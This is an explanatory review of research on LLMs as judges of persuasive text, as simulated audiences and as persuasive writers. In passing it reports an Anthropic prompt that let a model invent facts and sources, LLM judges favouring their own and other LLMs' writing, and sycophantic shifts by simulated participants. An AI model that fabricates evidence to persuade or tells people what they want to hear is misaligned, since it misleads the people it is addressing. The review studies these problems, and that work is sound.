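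One comparison measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The researchers took pairs of annotators who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one member of each pair with an LLM, and checked whether agreement fell. It didn't fall for several LLMs, and it rose with Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the annotators themselves often disagreed.

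The other comparison used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare each LLM's scores with the average of all fifteen annotators. Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of speeches:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Here larger models generally did better, with a sharp improvement at around 7 billion parameters, although o3 did poorly for such an advanced model. Asking for a short justification before the score helped most of the larger models slightly. Combining judges helped less than it had in the debate.org study. An ensemble of three weak judges did slightly better than its members, but an ensemble of strong judges did not, perhaps because strong judges share more of their mistakes.

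The tau values may overstate how well the judges assess quality. The collection mixes speeches by expert debaters with speeches by GPT-2, so a judge could rank many pairs correctly just by recognising the source of each speech. Ranking two good speeches by human experts is harder and closer to what a campaign would need when choosing between two drafts.

### The same order but different scores

Which LLM is the better judge sometimes depends on which measure you use. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, but a lower tau.

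| Speech | Average of 15 people | One typical person | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4.1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3.8 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3.6 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 3.3 | 3 | 1 |

The LLM puts all ten pairs of speeches in the same order as the panel, so τ = (10 − 0) / 10 = 1. But the LLM and the typical person give the same score to only one of the five speeches, B, so their observed agreement is 0.2. The person gives a 4 to 80% of the speeches and a 3 to the rest, while the LLM gives each score to 20%, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. Kappa is therefore (0.2 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0. Partial credit for near misses raises kappa only to about 0.12, if the credit falls in equal steps as the two scores get further apart.

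The best LLM judges in the study ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores overall and spread their scores more widely. Qwen-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. The gap between its scores and people's was smaller for speeches assembled from human-written arguments.

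Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more decisive, and that averaging fifteen people's scores smooths out the extremes. Averaging does narrow the range of scores for individual speeches, but it doesn't shift the mean for a whole group of speeches, so it cannot explain the GPT-2 result. Either the annotators scored weak speeches leniently or the LLM's scores were harsh.

A researcher who only wants to know which speech is better can ignore this difference, but it matters a lot to someone who asks an LLM whether a message is good enough to use, or how much better one system is than another. In the invented example, the best and worst speeches are 1.1 points apart in people's ratings and 4 points apart in the LLM's.

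### Newer judges on plastics and the law

The LLMs in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each of 288 Americans picked the more persuasive argument in ten of the pairs, so about 58 people judged each pair. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72.0% of the pairs.

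The paper compares the LLM's 72.0% agreement with the majority to the 56.0% of cases in which two people agreed with each other, but agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one person. On average, 65.2% of the people who judged a pair were in the majority, so it is fairer to compare the LLM's 72.0% with about 65% for a typical person. With 50 pairs, the LLM's figure could be off by 12 points either way, so the LLM may be no better than a typical person, but it is unlikely to be much worse.

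Bamberger and colleagues also report that GPT-5-mini matched or beat a randomly chosen person's alignment with the other participants 84.1% of the time. Ties count in the LLM's favour, so even a coin toss would score about 67%. It would pick the majority's choice on half the pairs, where it could not lose. On the other half, it would tie with the roughly 35% of people who were also in the minority, which gives a score of about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35.

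The gap between two arguments in GPT-5-mini's ranking did not clearly predict whether the model would agree with people about them. The researchers had already built this ranking from tens of thousands of the model's verdicts. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 12 of the 17 pairs ranked close together and 12 of the 16 ranked furthest apart. All the arguments concerned one topic and came from one LLM, so the study cannot show how GPT-5-mini would compare human writing with machine writing.

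Experts don't necessarily agree with one another more than members of the public do. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four LLMs write legal arguments for both sides of 15 appeals on which real judges had split. Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one in each pair they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs (55.6%, kappa = 0.116), almost exactly as often as two members of the public agreed about plastics.

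The researchers also had 20 LLM versions, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, decide the cases after reading arguments from both sides. The LLM judges and both graduates favoured GPT-5.1's arguments. The LLM judges consistently found those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, least persuasive, but one graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro last and the other ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 last.

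This is weak evidence that the LLMs and the graduates prefer different arguments. Each graduate judged only 90 comparisons involving each writer, so a win rate could be off by ten percentage points, and GPT-4o won 44% of its comparisons with one graduate and 49% with the other. The tasks also differed, since the graduates compared arguments for the same side while the LLMs decided between opposing sides.

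A more serious problem was that the LLM judges' decisions depended on the order of the arguments. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in cases that set GPT-4o against GPT-5.1, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Checking how often a judge chooses the first party can miss this problem. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning chose the first party 51% of the time, close to an even split, but changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order was reversed.

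### GPT-4.1 against expert debaters

The comparisons so far check LLM ratings against human ratings of the same texts, but Sternlicht and colleagues also used LLMs to judge speeches that people had not rated. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, write 152 speeches on the same topics as the expert debaters' speeches, and the best judge from each of five model families scored them. All five judges scored GPT-4.1's speeches above the experts'.

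The paper's discussion presents this as a sign that modern LLMs can outperform people at writing speeches, but its limitations section says that human annotators might have scored the speeches differently. They might well have agreed with the LLM judges, since crowdworkers in *I understand your perspective* preferred LLM arguments to human comments. But the LLM judges' scores can't settle the question, for several reasons.

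The researchers had validated the judges only on the original collection, where the machine-written speeches were mostly awkward. A judge may correctly give GPT-2's speeches low scores and still be unable to compare a fluent modern LLM's speeches with a skilled person's. The judges' scores also differed most from people's on fully machine-written text.

The study also compared transcripts of people talking with text written by GPT-4.1, which came in tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. Llama 3.3 70B's explanations of its scores included more praise for coherence and clarity when the speech came from GPT-4.1 than when it came from any other source. An audience listening to both speeches might have noticed the difference between spoken and written style less.

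Finally, LLM judges may be biased towards the way LLMs write. Researchers have investigated whether a judge favours text from its own model and whether LLMs in general favour LLM text.

### Do judges favour their own model?

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own work highly may be rating it accurately. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of their quality and counts only the excess as bias.

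*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found that even this can overstate the problem. A judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers is right, and may choose its own by accident. The researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and measured how much less often the judge chose it. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of beating the other answer, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers a lower chance than it gave other models'. Across the experiments they repeated, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some models still showed a sizeable bias, including Gemma 2 9B, at 22.9 points on one dataset.

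Those experiments mostly used older models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a task with no writing style to recognise. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

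Some models made better selections, which nearly every judge scored highly, and some judges were more generous than others. After the researchers adjusted for both and left out two judges that barely told the selections apart (at least 81% of their ratings on each quality fell on two neighbouring scores), the models favoured their own selections by an average of 0.003 points. In the unadjusted scores, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. GPT-5.5 gave its own an average of 5.78 and the others 4.92.

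The judges were then told who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than those labelled as coming from "another language model", and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges showed this pattern. Telling an LLM judge where a persuasive message came from may therefore change the score it gives.

Sternlicht and colleagues did not name the writers in their prompts, so labels can't explain the scores for GPT-4.1. Judges from OpenAI could still favor its writing because the style resembles their own. Chae and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because they designed their test to exclude style.

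### A taste that LLMs share

Using judges from other model families helps with part of this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B both preferred GPT-4.1's speeches to the experts', though neither had written any of the speeches compared, so a model's bias toward its own writing can't be the whole explanation. But if LLMs tend to prefer the same kind of prose, adding judges from more families won't correct for that preference.

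There is good evidence that LLMs prefer text written by LLMs, though it comes from older models. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), five LLMs wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, and the same five chose between each description and one written by a person. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The LLMs chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which LLM was choosing, while people chose them only 36% of the time.

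Own-model bias contributed little to the models' preference for LLM text. For products, the models chose LLM text 78.8% of the time when they had written it themselves and 77.5% when another model had. Across all three kinds of text, the own-model advantage was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points, but it could easily have missed an advantage of two or three.

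A judge from another company may still be the better choice. *Play Favorites* (2025), which uses human scores as a reference, found that GPT and Claude judges favoured text from their own model families. Żatuchin found no sign of family bias, but only two of the five models came from the same company, which is too few for a useful test.

People disliked LLM prose in the product experiment, but human readers in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found stories by people and by LLMs largely indistinguishable in quality. An LLM judge that saw only the text strongly favoured the LLM stories. It gave them all perfect scores for originality and several other qualities, so its scores could not be used to rank those stories by originality.

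LLM judges seem to favour LLM writing partly for its wording. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers favoured scientific papers written by LLMs. When an LLM reworded human papers without changing their content, their scores rose as their language became more like that of LLM papers. The LLM papers were shorter than the human ones, so a bias towards long texts can't explain the preference.

LLM judges seem to share a preference for the fluent, orderly prose of modern LLMs. The speeches by GPT-4.1 fit that description much better than transcripts of people talking do. The judges don't rate text highly just because a machine wrote it, given the scores that Qwen-72B gave to GPT-2.

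### Length and layout

LLM judges also tend to reward longer arguments. Bamberger and colleagues had three LLM judges rank thousands of arguments on five topics, with one judge per topic. In the main version of the experiment, length in characters alone explained 48% to 63% of the variation in the scores. When the LLM that wrote the arguments had more freedom to rephrase its points, length explained 20% to 42%.

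Rating longer arguments higher may be reasonable, since a longer argument may contain more evidence. Posters on ChangeMyView also gave more deltas to longer replies. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to add words without adding substance.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested judges for bias toward longer answers, using 50 pairs of answers to questions. One answer in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score was the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer answer.

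| Judge | Preference for longer text | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models preferred padded answers, but GPT-4o and Claude did not. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers, though with only 50 pairs this could be chance. All five judges usually favoured the longer answer when the extra length was useful. In another 25 pairs, where the shorter answer had been cut off partway, each judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

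Formatting had a larger effect on most of the judges. Soumik presented the same content both as plain prose and with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. These were answers to questions, and readers may want bullet points in an answer more than in a speech, so the gap between LLMs and people could differ for persuasive messages.

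Length probably doesn't explain the scores for GPT-4.1's speeches, because Sternlicht and colleagues capped the speeches at 600 words, close to the average for the original collection. Layout and polish are more likely causes. The researchers could test this by having a human editor turn the experts' transcripts into clean, well-organised text without changing the arguments. If the LLM judges' preference for GPT-4.1 then shrank, presentation would account for at least part of it. To find out whether people share the preference, the researchers would also need to have a panel like the original fifteen annotators rate both sets of speeches.

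## Do simulated audiences respond to persuasion as people do?

Simulated participants are meant to measure attitude change more directly than LLM judges can. If their answers changed as people's do, researchers could test hundreds of messages without recruiting anyone. So far, LLMs have been fairly good at predicting which treatments have larger average effects when the treatments are quite different. They have been much worse at predicting the size of those effects, and the audiences they simulate often change their views far more readily than people do.

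### Building a simulated participant

The usual procedure copies a before-and-after experiment with people:

1. The researcher writes a profile, such as "You are a 67-year-old retired nurse", often adding the person's education, politics and answers to a few survey questions.
2. The LLM reads the profile and says how much it agrees with a claim.
3. It reads a persuasive message or talks with a persuader, which is often another LLM.
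4. It answers the same question again.
5. The researcher repeats this with many profiles and averages the changes.

Some researchers skip the first answer and compare simulated readers of the message with simulated readers of something else, like a control group.

Simulated audiences can be based on real people. *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (2024) used an LLM to simulate all 7,286 participants in an earlier persuasion experiment in 15 countries. Each prompt gave one participant's demographic details, their ratings of how vulnerable they felt politically, socially and economically, and the version of a gloomy economic news article they had read. The LLM then rated five statements from 1 to 7, two on whether the article was persuasive and three on whether it made the reader want to act. The real participants had rated the same statements, so the researchers could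 compare each simulated answer with a human one.

Other studies invent their profiles, so they have no real people's answers to compare with the simulated ones. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) used 18 made-up people with 11 attributes each, and found that persuasion worked better when the two speakers shared more attributes. The paper treats this as validation of the profiles, since people also tend to be drawn to people like themselves. But LLMs learn from text that describes this tendency, so a model could reproduce it without responding to arguments as people do. As Noels and colleagues point out, fully synthetic studies assume that LLMs accurately model people's resistance to persuasion.

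### One climate campaign, three audiences

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested that assumption by running the same experiment on three audiences. The first was American adults recruited online. The second was simulated participants, each based on one of those adults. The third was wholly synthetic people, each assembled by a program from lists of names, jobs, hobbies, places and climate views.

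Every participant received one of 12 interventions about climate change and plastic, each combining one of three formats with one of four strategies. The formats were a fixed text, a chatbot that didn't adapt to the person, and a chatbot that asked about the person's life and tailored its replies. The strategies were having participants picture their future selves, appealing to moral duty and social norms, suggesting concrete actions, and letting the LLM choose its own approach. Each chat lasted up to five rounds.

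The paper's abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants but also lists three groups of 1,200, which would make 3,600. The researchers removed people who failed an attention check, rushed or left answers out. That left 1,129 real, 1,129 simulated and 1,200 synthetic participants, or 3,458 in all.

The table shows average changes in percentage points of each scale, mostly for the chatbot that didn't adapt.

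| Outcome | Real people | Simulated from their data | Wholly synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The messages barely changed real people's responses but changed those of both artificial audiences a lot. The closest match was on belief in climate change, where the simulated participants shifted about 1.5 points more than the people they were based on, but this gap grows to 7.5 points after adjusting for the two groups' different starting points.

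Plastic use is a good check on the method because a short conversation can't change how much plastic someone has been using. Real people gave almost the same answer before and after the conversation, but the simulated participants changed theirs by about a fifth of the scale. Doudkin and colleagues attribute this change to a bias towards socially desirable answers.

Real data made the simulations more accurate on the first three outcomes, but not on plastic use. Even with real data, the simulated participants' intention to act before the intervention averaged 77 out of 100, compared with 71 for the people they were copied from.

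The researchers chose the four strategies partly because they did best in an earlier test on 15,000 synthetic participants. That test did not predict that the strategies would have almost no effect on real people. The paper highlights two small positive effects in people, one on intentions (p = 0.04) and one on sustainable consumption (p = 0.034), but with so many outcomes and conditions, chance alone could easily produce two such results.

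Doudkin and colleagues also checked whether the strategies that worked best on synthetic participants worked best on people, and found strongly negative correlations, down to −0.97. But each correlation rests on just four strategies, so it has to exceed 0.95 in size to be statistically significant. The averages for people were also so close together that their order was mostly luck, so the experiment can't show whether synthetic audiences rank strategies well.

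The study also lacked a control group that received no persuasion. Some of the change in the artificial participants' answers may therefore come from being asked the same question twice, if the repetition acted as a cue for the LLM to change its answer.

### Anthropic's failed attempt

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated their support for a claim before and after reading an argument. The researchers also tried using models in place of the human readers, but the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness". They give no figure, so the correlation could have been anything from modest to zero.

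They suggest three causes. The models may have overrated their own arguments (self-preference), changed their stance to be agreeable (sycophancy), or lacked the social understanding needed to judge persuasion. Nobody tested these explanations. Self-preference would distort a comparison between Claude's arguments and people's, but wouldn't necessarily affect a ranking of Claude's arguments alone. Sycophancy would inflate every score, but would spoil the ranking only if the model agreed so readily that its scores bunched together at the top. A model that didn't understand what persuades people could get the order wrong even without either bias.

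The mismatch may also be partly due to the human scores. Only three people read each argument, and most of them changed their answer by one point on a seven-point scale or not at all. An average of three such changes depends heavily on who the readers were, so even an excellent simulated audience might have matched it poorly.

### Trust and support moved Llama, facts impressed people

A simulated audience that overreacts could still be useful if the same kinds of argument moved it and people. Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked at this with Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. One copy of the model played a climate sceptic and another tried to convince it. Their conversation had five steps:

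1. The sceptic calls climate change a hoax.
2. The convincer makes one argument.
3. The sceptic replies.
4. The convincer asks whether the sceptic now believes that climate change is real and caused by people.
5. The sceptic answers yes or no and explains why.

The researchers wrote the first and fourth steps in advance and the model wrote the rest. They told the convincer to use one of nine approaches, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust, giving emotional support or showing respect (which they call "status"). They ran 100 conversations for each combination of approach and sceptic.

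Only trust and support persuaded a moderately stubborn sceptic more than half the time. Status succeeded about 40% of the time, and knowledge came fourth. Open disagreement and appeals to group identity did worse than an argument written without special instructions.

Crowdworkers then compared pairs of these arguments and picked the more convincing one. Their top four approaches were the same as the model's, but in a different order. Knowledge came first by a wide margin, and support counted for less than it had with the model. Knowledge also came first in an earlier analysis of Reddit comments that had changed people's opinions, so the model seems to have undervalued facts or overvalued warmth.

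The crowdworkers' choices measure perceived persuasiveness, though, and they weren't chosen for being climate sceptics. They also saw only arguments that had persuaded Llama, so they never saw any that might have persuaded many people but not the model. Length may matter too, since the approaches that worked best on Llama also tended to produce longer arguments.

Breum and colleagues made the simulated sceptic more or less stubborn by changing its instructions. The soft sceptic was "not entirely sure climate change is real", while the hard one was "difficult to convince". Moving from soft to moderate cut the success rate by 48% on average, and moving from moderate to hard cut it by another 73%, so the hard sceptic was persuaded roughly a seventh as often as the soft one. Breum and colleagues consider this a realistic feature of the simulation, but it also means that the success rate depends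 on a sentence the researcher made up. To predict how many real sceptics would change their minds, researchers would first have to find the wording that makes the model as stubborn as those sceptics.

### Validating a simulated persuadee

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, present stronger claims for simulated audiences. In their test, one LLM argues for a claim and another, the persuadee, rates its agreement from 1 to 5 as the conversation goes on. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took both roles. The researchers used 961 debatable claims and 817 false answers to factual questions. They divide each change by the largest change possible in that direction:

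- If agreement rises, score = (final − initial) / (5 − initial)
- If agreement falls, score = (final − initial) / (initial − 1)

The formula corrects for how much room each persuadee has to move, but as a result it sometimes rewards reinforcement more than conversion. A persuadee who goes from 2 to 4 has switched from opposing the claim to supporting it and scores 2/3 ≈ 0.67, while one who goes from 4 to 5 already supported the claim but scores 1.

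Bozdag and colleagues report that their results align with human judgment, for two reasons. First, the models' persuasiveness follows similar trends to those in Anthropic's experiment with human readers. However, only three models appear in both studies (Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus), and three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. Second, human annotations agree with the scores that persuadees give themselves. This supports treating a persuadee's score as a fair summary of its stated view, but it doesn't show that a person in the same conversation would have ended up with that view.

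A persuader could also look dangerous or harmless depending on which model it is trying to persuade. GPT-4o resisted false claims over 50% more strongly than Llama 3.3 70B did.

Using the same simulated persuadee doesn't make different tests agree either. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. They used the same simulated persuadee and the same judge wherever a test needed one. One test was adapted from Bozdag and colleagues' debatable claims. In others, models tried to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat or to donate money to a con artist.

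Seven models came first in at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 led two tests and came last in another. Across the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average rank correlation between tests was only 0.25. Refusals explain part of this low agreement, because a model that declines to play a con artist scores zero for persuasion. Leaving refusals out raised the agreement somewhat. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but tests of manipulation did not agree with them or with each other.

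None of this shows which tests, if any, match people. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite their own review, which found that LLMs agreed strongly with people when the methods scored arguments, but that agreement was mixed when the methods measured changes in belief or behaviour. An LLM therefore seems to be a safer stand-in for someone rating a message than for someone the message might persuade.

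### Better results for average effects

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for simulation. It draws on a much larger set of experiments, with 476 measured effects from 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond in each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

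The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), uses a slightly different set of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data cutoff, so memorization can't be the main explanation. Widely used open-weight models also did well. But the predictions consistently overestimated effect sizes.

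The researchers also tried 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower, but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts.

A likely reason for the drop is that the treatments in a megastudy are all designed to change the same outcome, so their effects may differ less. The 70 experiments covered many subjects, and a forecaster could do well just by telling the large effects from those close to zero. Choosing between persuasive messages is usually harder because their effects tend to differ little, as Tappin and Hewitt estimated for health messages. A correlation of 0.85 across very different experiments therefore doesn't mean GPT-4 could pick the best of five blood donation appeals.

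Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, which asked models to forecast the findings of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, almost the same as the combined forecasts of 119 experts (0.87). The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07. Such a large difference between two generations is a reason not to generalise from the failures of early models, including the Llama 2 sceptic and whichever models Anthropic tried in 2024.

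### The right order but the wrong size

These findings are compatible with Doudkin and colleagues' results, because exaggeration alone does not change a correlation. Suppose a nurse, a student, a driver and a farmer each read three messages about giving blood, and a researcher builds a simulation of each person. The invented figures below are changes in agreement on a 100-point scale, with the readers in that order.

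| Message | Changes in the four people | Average | Changes in their simulations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 2 | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 10 |
| B | 0, 0, 16, 0 | 4 | 13, 15, 13, 15 | 14 |
| C | 20, 0, 0, 4 | 6 | 17, 19, 19, 17 | 18 |

The simulated averages rank the messages correctly and correlate perfectly with the real averages. This is because each simulated average equals 6 plus twice the real one, and adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a correlation. But the simulations overstate the effect of A fivefold and of C threefold.

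The simulations also fail to show who responds to which message. Most people in the example ignore most messages but occasionally respond strongly to one. The simulated readers all respond to every message by similar amounts. A blood bank that sends everyone message C, the most effective one in the simulation, moves people by an average of 6 points. If it knew each person's best message, it would send A to the student, B to the driver and C to the other two, for an average of (20 + 8 + 16 + 4) / 4 = 12. The simulation can't identify these matches, because every simulated reader responds most to C.

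Real simulations have the same lack of variety. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) cites several studies in which LLM answers clustered too tightly. This exaggerates effects in a second way, because researchers often report them in standard deviations. If both real and simulated people move by 5 points, but real answers have a standard deviation of 25 and simulated ones 10, the standardized effect is 0.2 for people and 0.5 for the simulation. Low variation also makes the margin of error look too small.

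In Doudkin and colleagues' experiment, the amount by which simulated participants exaggerated real shifts varied widely between outcomes. Their shift was about 3.5 times the real one for policy support, 8 times for sustainable consumption and 16 times for intentions. These ratios are imprecise because the real shifts were so small. Researchers could correct for a constant exaggeration by testing a few messages on people, working out the ratio and dividing by it, but here a correction based on one outcome would still clearly have failed on another.

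### Predicting individuals

Detailed information about a person helps a model predict what that person thinks. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to LLM agents. The agents reproduced people's answers to a long-running American social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

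This is an impressive result, but it concerns existing opinions, which an interview may reveal more or less directly. It doesn't test whether the agents can predict how an opinion will change. An agent that always repeated its person's first answer would do well on a repeated survey but be useless for testing messages. The simulated participants in the climate experiment, which were also based on real people's data, had the opposite fault of changing their opinions too much.

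Less thorough copies of people do worse even at reproducing existing opinions. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", LLMs set up to imitate particular people, failed to replicate those people's views.

LLMs also have trouble predicting when a treatment works better for some people or in some situations, which anyone tailoring messages to different audiences needs to know. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects (whether a treatment works overall) but only 47% of the interactions (whether its effect depends on something else).

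Training on experimental data may narrow the gap between simulated audiences and people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, their best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of people's answers. This method directly addresses the lack of variety in simulated answers because the model is trained on individual answers instead of averages. A before-and-after test like Doudkin and colleagues' would be needed to show whether it also makes simulated people harder to persuade.

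Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider simulated samples too unreliable to replace people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* proposes combining LLM predictions with human answers instead. A researcher runs the experiment on people, has an LLM predict their answers, and uses the real answers to measure how far off the predictions are. Good predictions can make the estimated effect more precise, so a blood donation campaign could recruit fewer readers for each message, but it would still need some.

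## Does a message written by an LLM persuade as well as one written by a person?

Since 2022, single messages written by LLMs have persuaded roughly as well as those written by people, at least ordinary people. Hölbling and colleagues found that the average difference across studies was almost zero (g = 0.02). We can learn little from that average about which people an LLM can match. A blood bank whose volunteers write its social media posts needs to know how an LLM compares with a volunteer, while a political party that can afford a consultant needs to know how it compares with one.

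### Ordinary people writing for a bonus

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 4,829 Americans, run in late 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. The first experiment was about banning smoking in public places, and the second was about banning assault weapons.

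For the smoking ban, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages and 50 people recruited online wrote another 50, all in response to the same request for about 200 words. The human writers had to support the ban, and whoever wrote the most persuasive message would win $100. A control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. Another group read GPT-3 messages that other people had each picked as the most promising of five.

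The table shows how much more each group's support rose than the control group's, in points.

| Message | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an LLM | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| Written by a person | 3.36 | 2.35 |
| Written by an LLM, picked by a person | 5.04 | 2.35 |

In the third experiment, which had no human-written messages, LLM messages raised support for four other policies, including a carbon tax, by an average of 3.15 points.

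LLM and human messages had similar effects in both direct comparisons, but the effects were so small that a large relative difference is still possible. In an average of the two experiments that gives more weight to the more precise one, the LLM messages moved readers 0.3 points less than the human messages, with a 95% interval from 1.3 points less to 0.7 points more. The human messages moved readers by about 2.7 points on the same basis, so the LLM messages could have been from half as effective to about a quarter more effective. Bai and colleagues calculate that their data favour "no difference" by more than 20 to 1, but that ratio depends on the size of the difference in the alternative hypothesis. An alternative with a gap of half a point would have fitted the data much better than the one they used.

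About 94% of those who read an LLM message in the second experiment thought a human had written it. Yet readers rated the writers of LLM messages as better informed, more logical and less angry than the writers of human messages, whom they rated as more inclined to tell stories. These impressions were associated with attitude change, which Bai and colleagues take as a hint that LLM and human messages persuade in different ways. It is only a hint because readers rated the writers after reading the messages, and being persuaded may have led them to see the writer as more logical.

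LLM and human messages had similar effects on average, but they may have persuaded different people. The LLM messages had more effect on people who already leaned towards the policy, and the effect grew by about half a point for every ten points of initial support. The human messages showed no such pattern. This analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds, the LLM messages were better at strengthening existing support than at winning over opponents.

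### Anthropic's 250-word arguments

Anthropic's 2024 experiment also used lay writers, but it covered emerging issues, such as ethical rules for space exploration, rather than topics on which people had already taken sides. The researchers chose 28 issues and wrote two opposing claims on each, 56 in all. Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, again with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it.

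The human arguments scored highest, but the difference between their scores and those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, was not statistically significant. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones, among both small and large models.

Opus's score is an average over four prompts. One asked for a compelling case, one for an expert's mix of logos, pathos and ethos, and one for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to make up facts and sources, and produced the most persuasive arguments overall. A user who tried all four and kept the best argument would probably get better results than the average, but partly because of made-up evidence. The human writers weren't told they could invent evidence, so a fairer comparison would leave out the fourth prompt, which would probably lower the models' scores a little.

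The control condition was also unusual, in that participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their answers barely moved, which shows that they weren't answering at random, but not how far their answers would drift on a question they were unsure about. Any such drift should affect the scores of human and LLM arguments about equally, so it matters more for estimating the size of the effects than for comparing the two.

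Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, found reasons to doubt that single messages by newer models will keep getting more persuasive at the rate Anthropic observed, which would soon put the models far ahead of lay writers. They tested 720 messages by 24 models on 25,982 people, and the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both has little to gain from being bigger.

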